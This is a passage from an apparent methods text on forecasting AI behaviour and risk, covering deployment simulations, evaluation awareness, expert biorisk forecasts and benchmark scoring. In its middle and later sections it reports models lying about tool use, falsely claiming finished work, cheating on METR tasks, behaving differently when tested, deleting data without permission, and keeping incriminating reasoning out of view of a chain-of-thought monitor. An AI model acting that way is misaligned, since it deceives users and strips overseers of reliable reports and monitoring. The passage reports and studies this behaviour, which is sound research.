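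The first forecaster can also work out which results would count against the prediction. Allowing for uncertainty about the rate, there is a 5.5% chance of no completions in ten more attempts and a 2.3% chance of eight or more. If an extreme result counts as evidence against the prediction only when its chance is below 5%, only eight or more completions would qualify. A prediction based on so few attempts is therefore hard to prove wrong with another ten.

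Filling in the second blank, for a defended company network, requires a prior about how much alarms, staff and unfamiliar software would reduce the model's success. The ten attempts on the range provide no data about any of these, so two careful forecasters could choose very different numbers.

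## Simulating deployment and checking predictions after release

Two forecasters who disagree about the risk to a defended network can both justify their priors, and a single attack won't show who was right. Recording the outcomes of many forecasts will eventually show who forecasts better, but attacks on one company are too rare for this. A chat assistant with millions of users produces far more events to check.

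### Predicting test results in advance

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) proposes testing forecasters as well as models. In a "prediction evaluation", a developer's team sees the results of one set of tests and predicts how the model will do on a second set that the team hasn't run. A judge then runs the second set and grades the predictions. Chan reasons that a team that can't predict the results of more tests probably can't predict how the model will behave in real use either, since users' requests vary even more.

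Chan imagines a regulator that has to approve risky models before release. The regulator builds a wider range of the same kind of tasks as the developer's own tests, describes them in detail, and asks the developer whether the model will succeed on each one. The developer makes its predictions under supervision so that it can't run the tests first. If the predictions are little better than chance, the regulator might ask for more tests, require closer monitoring, or block the release.

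Chance is a poor benchmark when most answers are the same. If the model succeeds on 90% of the tasks, a developer who always answers "yes" will be right 90% of the time. Chan also suggests a more demanding comparison, with people who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute.

Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worthwhile. A developer that doubts its tests could just run more of them instead of making predictions. It may also be that nobody predicts test results well, in which case the scores would not distinguish good developers from bad ones. And if a regulator penalises underestimates of dangerous capabilities more than overestimates, because underestimates can do more harm, developers will have a reason to exaggerate the capabilities they predict. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction and penalising developers who consistently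 overestimate.

### Calibration and the logarithmic score

Yes-or-no predictions also hide how confident the forecaster is, since someone who is 51% sure gives the same answer as someone who is 99% sure. If forecasters give probabilities, a judge can check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 10% chance, about 10% of them happen.

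Two forecasts can be equally well calibrated but not equally useful. Suppose two people forecast whether the commuter's bus will be late on each of her 200 working days. One says 17.5% every day. The other checks the weather and says 40% on wet days and 10% on dry ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, because those are the rates in her notes, but the second forecaster is much more useful to someone about to leave the house.

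The logarithmic score captures this difference. A forecaster who gives an event probability *p* receives the penalty

$$-\ln p \ \text{ if the event happens}, \qquad -\ln(1-p) \ \text{ if it does not.}$$

Over the 200 days, the first forecaster's average penalty is 0.46 and the second's is 0.41, so the second does better.

This score also gives forecasters no reason to exaggerate. Someone who believes there is a 40% chance of a late bus expects a penalty of 0.67 if she says 40%, 0.78 if she says 20% and 0.75 if she says 60%. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the bus is late, the penalty is 0.92 for a forecast of 40%, 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and infinite for a forecast of zero.

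### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried something close to Chan's proposal, with real use in place of the second set of tests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), describe a procedure with five steps:

1. Sample users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
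2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how many replies it flags. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The result is a conditional prediction. One of them, written out in full, would be:

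> If OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT, and users write to it much as they wrote to GPT-5.2, the grader will flag about 198 of every 100,000 replies for lying about tools.

The observed rate was 207. Since the same graders produce both numbers, the comparison shows whether OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag. A grader that misses some kind of deception will miss it before and after release, so the forecast will still look accurate.

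Williams and colleagues removed identifying details from about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They used conversations only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, employees and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories of misbehaviour cover forbidden content, such as harassment, and misaligned behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work the model hasn't done.

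The main test used GPT-5.4. The team registered its first forecasts publicly on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes in the figures for the baseline forecasts. Correcting them made the simulation look worse, which makes the revised results more credible. But they acknowledge that the revised results are no longer a strict test of a plan fixed in advance.

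### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Among forbidden-content categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 of 13 (54%).

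Three of the six wrong predictions from the challenging prompts concern extremism. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test could not predict a change. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the challenging prompts seven times. Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation was right 74% of the time and the challenging prompts 59%.

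Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. This is weak evidence of accurate forecasting, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others with every model, and any forecast that ranks them roughly correctly will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

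That "same rate as last time" forecast was hard to beat. The simulation had the better logarithmic score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly worse, and the test gave *p* = 0.66. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about 66% of the time. Some of the individual forecasts show why the overall result was a draw:

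| Flagged replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first three rows, the simulation gave useful warning of a change. In the fourth, it predicted a large improvement, but the rate rose. The last row shows the worst error in the study, for "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this behavior would become rarer with GPT-5.4, but it became about three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

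The logarithmic score gives more weight to errors about common behaviours, which a safety team might not do. The forecast for false facts was too low by a factor of only 2.5, but it added about 40% more to the simulation's penalty than the forecast for calculator hacking did, because false facts are nine times as common. An error of the same proportion in a very rare behaviour would hardly affect the average, even if the behaviour were catastrophic. Williams and colleagues therefore use the score for their formal tests and mostly describe errors as multiples. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 times by that measure, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

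The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. This split favours the simulation in the first group and the old rate in the second, because the old rate is by definition far off when rates change a lot and close when they change little. But a developer who just repeats the old rate can never predict a change, and they most need warning of a change when deciding whether to release a model. It might be sensible to start from the old rate and move part of the way towards the simulated one.

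### Errors from the simulation and errors from changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions of deployment, or because users send the new model different requests. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues ran the simulation again after GPT-5.4's release, using conversations that people had had with GPT-5.4. These requests come from the same traffic as the real GPT-5.4 rate, so any difference between the simulated rate and the real one must come from the simulated conditions or from chance. Any difference between simulating GPT-5.4 on old requests and on new ones comes from the change in traffic.

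Suppose the rate is 10 per 100,000 when the new model answers old requests, 12 when it answers new requests in simulation, and 30 in real use. The change in traffic raises the rate by a factor of 1.2, and the difference between simulated and real conditions raises it by a factor of 2.5, so the forecast is one third of the real rate. If the two errors go in opposite directions, they can partly cancel.

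The largest errors came mainly from the simulated conditions. If those had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was an engineering shortcut, which they have since fixed. They had generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users. If they are right, later forecasts should be considerably better.

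Changes in traffic had a surprisingly small effect, but this result comes from a series of similar models released a few months apart. Even then, rates for a single model often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

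Williams and colleagues say that readers should treat the forecasts as "estimates conditional on the sampled traffic distribution". The procedure changes the model but keeps the same requests, whereas a real release changes both. If a new model can book travel or run a company's accounts for the first time, people will ask it for things that nobody asked its predecessor. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after such a change in capability.

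The method also misses behaviour too rare to appear in the sample, so forecasters need the extrapolation methods described earlier to predict it. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit, and there is little evidence about how well it works. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but this was the only new misalignment the team knew of in the period, and it was fairly common.

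### Whether models can tell a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model may behave better when it thinks it is being watched, so any prediction based on tests may not hold in deployment. Replayed conversations should reduce this problem because real people wrote them for their own purposes.

Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. First, they showed a separate copy of the model a complete record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. Second, they searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Third, they searched the chain of thought for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will check or grade the work.

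| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". When the model mistook real conversations for tests, it was often because users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments.

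A model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it while working. The model identified every run of SWE-Bench, a public programming benchmark, as a test, but its reasoning during those runs never mentioned an alignment test. The second and third rows are therefore more relevant to whether awareness affects behaviour, although they miss anything the model doesn't write down. An automated monitor also judged that this kind of reasoning influenced the model's decisions much more in the alignment tests than in real use.

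Oddly, the simulation scores lower than real use on all three measures. A reply in an online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because models sometimes suspect a test when a tool fails or a file has changed unexpectedly, and the basic simulation doesn't reproduce all of these mishaps. The gap is small compared with the gap with traditional tests, but it's another sign that the simulated conditions are a little too clean.

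### Simulating tools

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent may read files, run programs and send requests over a network. The files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that OpenAI wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. To make the responses realistic, they gave the simulating model a copy of the code as it was at the time, the record of the original conversation, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some network services. They then showed a language model judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same task. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6%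 of the time when the simulating model had none of this extra material, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A judge that guessed at random would be wrong 50% of the time.

This judge was GPT-5.4, and the team had adjusted the simulation over eight rounds to fool it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later test in which the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and mistook the simulated version for the real one 42% of the time. A more capable model may therefore notice differences that an earlier one missed. The record of the original conversation also becomes less useful when the new model approaches the task very differently, which is more likely in long agent runs.

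### What outsiders can check

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the main analysis. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute called WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected its million conversations by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share what they wrote. Forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Using the WildChat forecasts to pick the better-behaved of two models gave the right answer 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

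An outside auditor usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

The averages conceal a serious weakness in predicting misbehaviour by agents. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool returned. This is understandable, since the WildChat conversations they used date from 2023 and 2024. About two-thirds contain at most two messages from the user, and in 3% the user only says hello.

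Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical. Ordinary chats may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. But Sheahan and Carroll say that both rankings may also mostly reflect general quality, and that their judge may have favoured OpenAI's models. No developer except OpenAI has supplied private data for this comparison, so there is no evidence yet that WildChat predicts how often other developers' models misbehave in use.

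### Forecasts in system cards

OpenAI now publishes forecasts of this kind when it releases a model. In the GPT-5.6 card, dated July 9, 2026, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT would break its harassment policy. It expected forbidden sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and false claims of finished work to fall by about 30%. To estimate these changes, it simulated the old and new models on the same requests, so that faults in the simulation would affect both and largely cancel out.

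OpenAI treated a change as real if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for the number of behaviours it was tracking. With 20 behaviours that hadn't changed, that rule could produce about two false alarms. The predicted rise in sexual content could be a false alarm of this kind.

The card also reports that OpenAI could not fairly compare the experimental forecasts it had published for the previous model, GPT-5.5, with what happened, because it had since changed its simulation too much. OpenAI promises to prioritize such comparisons in future. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and sampling software until it has scored the forecasts made with them.

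OpenAI does report a rough check for its own staff's use of coding agents. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real use inside the company, it found increases of a similar size. In the Astra simulation, OpenAI found about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

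That drop is harder to interpret, because the monitor relies partly on the chain of thought to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. Part of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor now misses, although Astra also did better than Sol in tests of its actions. Checking the forecast against later use with the same monitor would not show whether this had happened, so OpenAI would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, such as records of what Astra did to files and accounts.

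## From the model's behaviour to consequences in the world

A prediction about a model's outputs covers only the first part of what must happen before anyone benefits or is harmed. OpenAI's forecast of how often replies will break its harassment policy does not predict how many people will be harassed, because some users will never send what the model wrote. Even records of what Astra did to files and accounts would not show whether anyone was harmed, since the owner of a deleted file may have had a copy.

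### The steps between an output and a harm

Suppose a fraudster uses a model to write a fake invoice. The company loses money only if the invoice is convincing (A), an employee approves it (B), and the payment goes through before anyone notices (C). The probability of a loss is

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B).$$

Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps. If the model writes a convincing invoice 60% of the time, employees approve 10% of convincing invoices, and half of the approved payments go through, the fraud succeeds 3% of the time. A model that always wrote a convincing invoice would raise this only to 5%. If the company then cut the last factor from 50% to 5% by phoning suppliers before paying, the fraud would succeed 0.5% of the time even with the better model.

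The formula is exact, but evaluators often don't have the right numbers for it. They may know how often a model completes each step, but not how often it completes all of them in the same run. Suppose a model completes each of three steps in half of its runs. If the steps are independent, it completes all three in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of runs. If instead half of the computers it attacks are badly set up, and it completes every step on those and none on the rest, each step still has a 50% success rate, but the model completes all three in 50% of runs. If every run that completes the first step fails the second, the model never completes all three.

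Testing the whole sequence avoids this problem, and AISI's cyber range does so for 32 steps. Multiplying separate estimates for that many steps would be risky even if each estimate assumed the model had completed the earlier steps, because small errors in the estimates can produce a large error in the result. A model with a 96% chance of completing each step will finish 27% of its attempts, while a model with a 99% chance will finish 72%.

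### When two sound studies don't combine

Different teams often measure different steps, so someone has to combine their results. Reynolds, who proposed the projectibility declaration, argued in July 2026 that good evidence for each of two inferences is not automatically good evidence for the two combined. The end of the first study has to match the start of the second in system, cases, conditions, outcome and period.

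His main example is legal research. A model answers 90% of test questions correctly when each question comes with the legal texts it needs. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that has to find the texts itself. These results don't show that memos reviewed by a firm's lawyers will nearly always be sound, because the first study didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations. If the application misses an important case on 20% of requests and the lawyers don't notice, a fifth of the final memos will be defective even though both results are true.

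Something similar happened with real products. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools drew on trusted legal databases. Reynolds cites a preregistered 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues, which found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries for tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and incomplete answers on more than 60% for the Thomson Reuters tool. The databases may well have been reliable, but the companies had offered no evidence that this made the answers reliable.

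A prediction can fail even when the two studies match in every respect. Let *B* be a system's benchmark score, *D* the quality of its draft, and *Z* the quality of the memo after a lawyer has reviewed it. Then

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D = d, B)\,P(D = d \mid B).$$

One study may show how draft quality depends on the benchmark score, and another how well review works on average. But the formula needs to know how well review works on drafts from systems with a particular score. Reynolds imagines that high-scoring systems mostly leave out cases, which reviewers struggle to notice, while low-scoring systems mostly invent citations, which reviewers easily catch. With invented counts, the result could be:

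| Memos out of 100 | High-scoring system | Low-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 10 | 40 |
| Defective after review, predicted from the average | 1 | 4 |
| Defective after review, actual | 5 | 0 |

The reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. A firm that applied this average to both systems would choose the high-scoring one and get worse memos.

Review can also work better on some requests than on others. In Reynolds's made-up results for the Ontario law firm, it reduces the share of defective memos from 19% to 0.5% for questions about a termination clause, but only from 26% to 9% for questions about notice periods. The firm can count the defects in its own reviewed memos instead of relying on a chain of inferences. Reynolds calls this "replacement", because the count takes the place of the inference from the benchmark. The count doesn't show that the benchmark predicted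 anything, and the firm couldn't find that out from only one system.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Leading language models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, planning and troubleshooting, which suggested that they could greatly help people attempting dangerous biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested whether the models help novices in a real laboratory. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. About half could use leading language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Both groups spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 working without guidance on tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

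In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group with only the internet. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with either a substantial benefit or a hindrance. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial with so few completions had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so this is another negative finding with low statistical power.

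The researchers also pooled the results for all five tasks in the trial. They estimate that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They didn't plan this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. But people with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The models probably helped somewhat, even if they didn't help more people finish within eight weeks.

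Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices because experts write the questions. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, participants who used the models more did no better. The groups with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. By the end, participants with models thought the models had helped them less than they had believed in the second week, while participants without models had become more convinced that models would have helped.

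The researchers provided a laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately without combining them into one project. The 5.2% is therefore not the chance that a novice with a language model could make a dangerous virus. Someone working alone would find it harder. But the models were from mid-2025 and participants had only four hours of training in how to use them, so newer models or more practised users might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case.

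### Asking experts about one step at a time

Researchers cannot ethically test the steps that would follow in a real attack, so they rely on expert judgement. One approach is to ask experts about each step separately.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method developed at SaferAI and applied mostly to cyberattacks. They break the risk from one kind of attack into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage if it does. They first estimate these values without AI, using past incidents where possible. Then they ask experts how the values would change given a benchmark result. For example, they ask how likely it is that a criminal group with full access to a model could develop a particular type of malware, if a certain coding task is the hardest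 the model can solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten.

Each expert's answer is a conditional prediction whose condition includes a test result. Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, so the researchers can draw a curve that relates benchmark performance to the chance of success at that step. Each expert gives a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values, and says how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. A computer then repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the total damage.

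In an invented example, 20 groups each make 10 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 5% chance of causing $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 15 per group and the chance of success to 8%, the expected damage rises to $24 million a year.

This calculation treats the number of groups and the chance of success as unrelated. Murray and colleagues make the same simplification, though they acknowledge that easier attacks may attract more attackers. Suppose it is equally likely that 10 groups are interested and attempts succeed 2% of the time, or that 30 groups are interested and attempts succeed 14% of the time. The averages are still 20 groups and 8%, but the expected damage is $33 million. As with the three steps at 50%, the averages alone are not enough to calculate the expected damage.

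The method is also slow, since one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. In a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the researchers consulted human experts about only one risk model and used language models to simulate experts for the others. The simulated experts disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, possibly because their assigned personalities were too similar, so their agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

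### Forecasts of an epidemic

Another approach is to ask forecasters directly for the probability of the final outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters. They estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first unconditionally and then given various AI capabilities.

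The median expert gave a risk of 0.3%, which rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting skills. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts forecast a 1.5% risk if this happened, but that figure may not apply to o3. The question placed the test result in early 2026, and experts who thought it was years away may have imagined a model with many other advances, most of which o3 lacked. If so, they took the test result as stronger evidence of those advances than it was. The novice trial fits this explanation, since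 o3 was among the models available to its participants, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

The trial also provided a way to check expert judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict its results. The median prediction was that 12% of people with only the internet would complete the core tasks, nearly twice the actual rate, and that 27% of people with language models would, about five times the actual rate. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest with medians of 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%. There were only 17 virologists, so this is weak evidence that expertise in virology makes forecasts worse, but it shows that experts can greatly overestimate how much a model helps.

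The same 77 people disagreed far more about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, the median fell slightly, to 0.2%, and the range narrowed a lot. They had also seen one another's forecasts by then, so some may have moved towards the group without better evidence.

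Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, combined estimates for separate steps to study a narrower danger, an epidemic that one person or a very small group causes deliberately. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his work and gave their own figures. The estimates from all three projects show how much the answers depend on the condition:

| Source | Annual risk without the condition | Condition | Annual risk given the condition |
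|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | 0.3% | AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, median respondent | 0.3% (middle half of answers: 0.005% to 1%) | A repeat of the novice trial finds 25% success with models and 5% without | 0.7% |
| Righetti | 0.15% (90% range: 0.02% to 1.4%) | AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus and helps with planning an attack | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
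| Righetti's reviewers, median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | The same | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The rows don't all concern the same event, so readers should compare the figures within each row before comparing rows. Righetti's central estimate rises about sevenfold with AI, but the top of his range with AI is more than 80 times the bottom. The increase may be less uncertain than the risk with or without AI. For example, if he has overestimated how many people would attempt an attack, both figures are too high, but the ratio between them may be about right.

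### Whether the numbers are too precise

A figure such as 0.3% looks like a measurement, and a reader who isn't shown the range of forecasts could easily miss that they differed by a factor of 200. Combining many guesses in a computer model can make them seem more scientific without adding any evidence. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found that existing studies were at an early stage and often speculative. Righetti himself notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have used similar models and reached vastly different conclusions. He also reports that many specialists want risk analyses of terrorism to be only partly numerical, because attacks are so rare.

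The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a guess. A company that releases a model with certain safeguards is acting as if the remaining risk is small enough to accept, whether or not anyone has written down how small. Murray and colleagues add that a number is easier to prove wrong than a word such as "significantly". If a risk model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and the damage hardly changes, its builders know to look for a mistake.

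This reply justifies writing the estimate down, but not relying on its exact value. A decision needs a more precise estimate when the alternatives are closer in value. Righetti puts the additional harm from AI in his scenario at about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at roughly $100 billion. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and prevents half of that harm. Its annual benefit would be $50 billion at his central estimate, and $2.5 billion if he had overestimated the harm by a factor of 20, which is still more than its cost. But if a regulator allowed a release only when the annual risk was below 0.5%, his range of 0.15% to 13% would include values on both sides of the limit, and reporting only the central 1.0% would hide that the risk might be low enough to allow the release.

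Nobody can check the headline figures. An event with a 0.3% chance each year happens about once in 330 years, so the outcome in 2028 will barely distinguish a forecast of 0.3% from one of 0.2%. Forecasts about the earlier steps are much easier to check. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions of how much AI will help people in cybersecurity trials before those trials take place. For biology, respondents to the survey by Parry and colleagues have already made such predictions. Their median forecast is that 7% of the group with language models would complete the core tasks if the novice trial were repeated with models from 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

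## Open-ended tasks

The people who forecast the novice trial knew what would count as success, because the researchers had chosen the laboratory tasks in advance. Companies want to give AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps by themselves) many jobs that are less clearly defined, such as finding out why customers are leaving or answering a research question that nobody has answered. Such tasks are open-ended, meaning that nobody can list the acceptable results, methods or circumstances before the work begins. A prediction about an open-ended task may lack a clear outcome, a complete condition, or both.

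### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the software tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, and found that the model often cheated. By METR's definition, a model cheats if it improves its results by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how they treat these attempts:

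| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The different treatments of cheating give different success rates. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at a task. It succeeds honestly in 40, fails honestly in 30, and cheats to pass the automatic check in 30. It completes the task by permitted means 40% of the time and passes the check by any means 70% of the time. Excluding the attempts where it cheats, it succeeds 57% of the time (40 out of 70).

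A customer who needs working software should use the 40% figure. The 57% figure applies only if the customer can stop the cheating and the model then succeeds as often on the attempts where it now cheats as it does on the others. If it cheats mainly when it can't do the task honestly, 57% is too high.

Even with an agreed rule, METR would have too little data. According to The Decoder, only 5 of the set's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the results for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval becomes very wide. The prompts and task wording may also affect how often a model cheats. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was probably not far ahead of the best existing models.

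The evaluator can define the outcome clearly in this case, for example as "passes the hidden tests without using a forbidden strategy". An observer can recognise that outcome as long as somebody can detect the cheating.

### Finished tasks and partly finished ones

Long office tasks raise a similar question about unfinished work. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, half of which take a skilled person more than about 1.6 hours. In one, an agent has to file an expense claim by reading a guide, finding receipts in an email account and a bank account, and asking the user about a record that doesn't match. The benchmark checks the computer's final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task and gives each task a score *s* between 0 and 1.

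There are two ways to average these scores over *N* tasks, which *RSIAgent* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, writes as

$$\text{Partial} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i, \qquad \text{Binary} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{s_i = 1\}.$$

The second formula counts only tasks with a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the original tests, with a partial score of 54.8%, but it fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks. The choice of formula can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but it fully completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%). Newer models may have improved on these figures.

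As with the steps completed on AISI's cyber range, partial progress matters to some users, such as someone willing to finish a claim by hand. But an agent could pass most checkpoints and still leave out an essential document, which would make the claim worthless.

Checkpoints can also fail to test what the user wanted. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the program checks only the places along the way, an agent can get credit for a driving route. *OSWorld 2.0* looked for such errors and for checks that would reject correct answers. It made the checks more tolerant where it could define the range of valid outputs, and otherwise tightened the instructions or removed the task.

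That is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it excludes the most open-ended tasks. The 20.6% is therefore a success rate for tasks whose finished state someone could write down. It is probably of little use for predicting success on a request like "make this report more persuasive".

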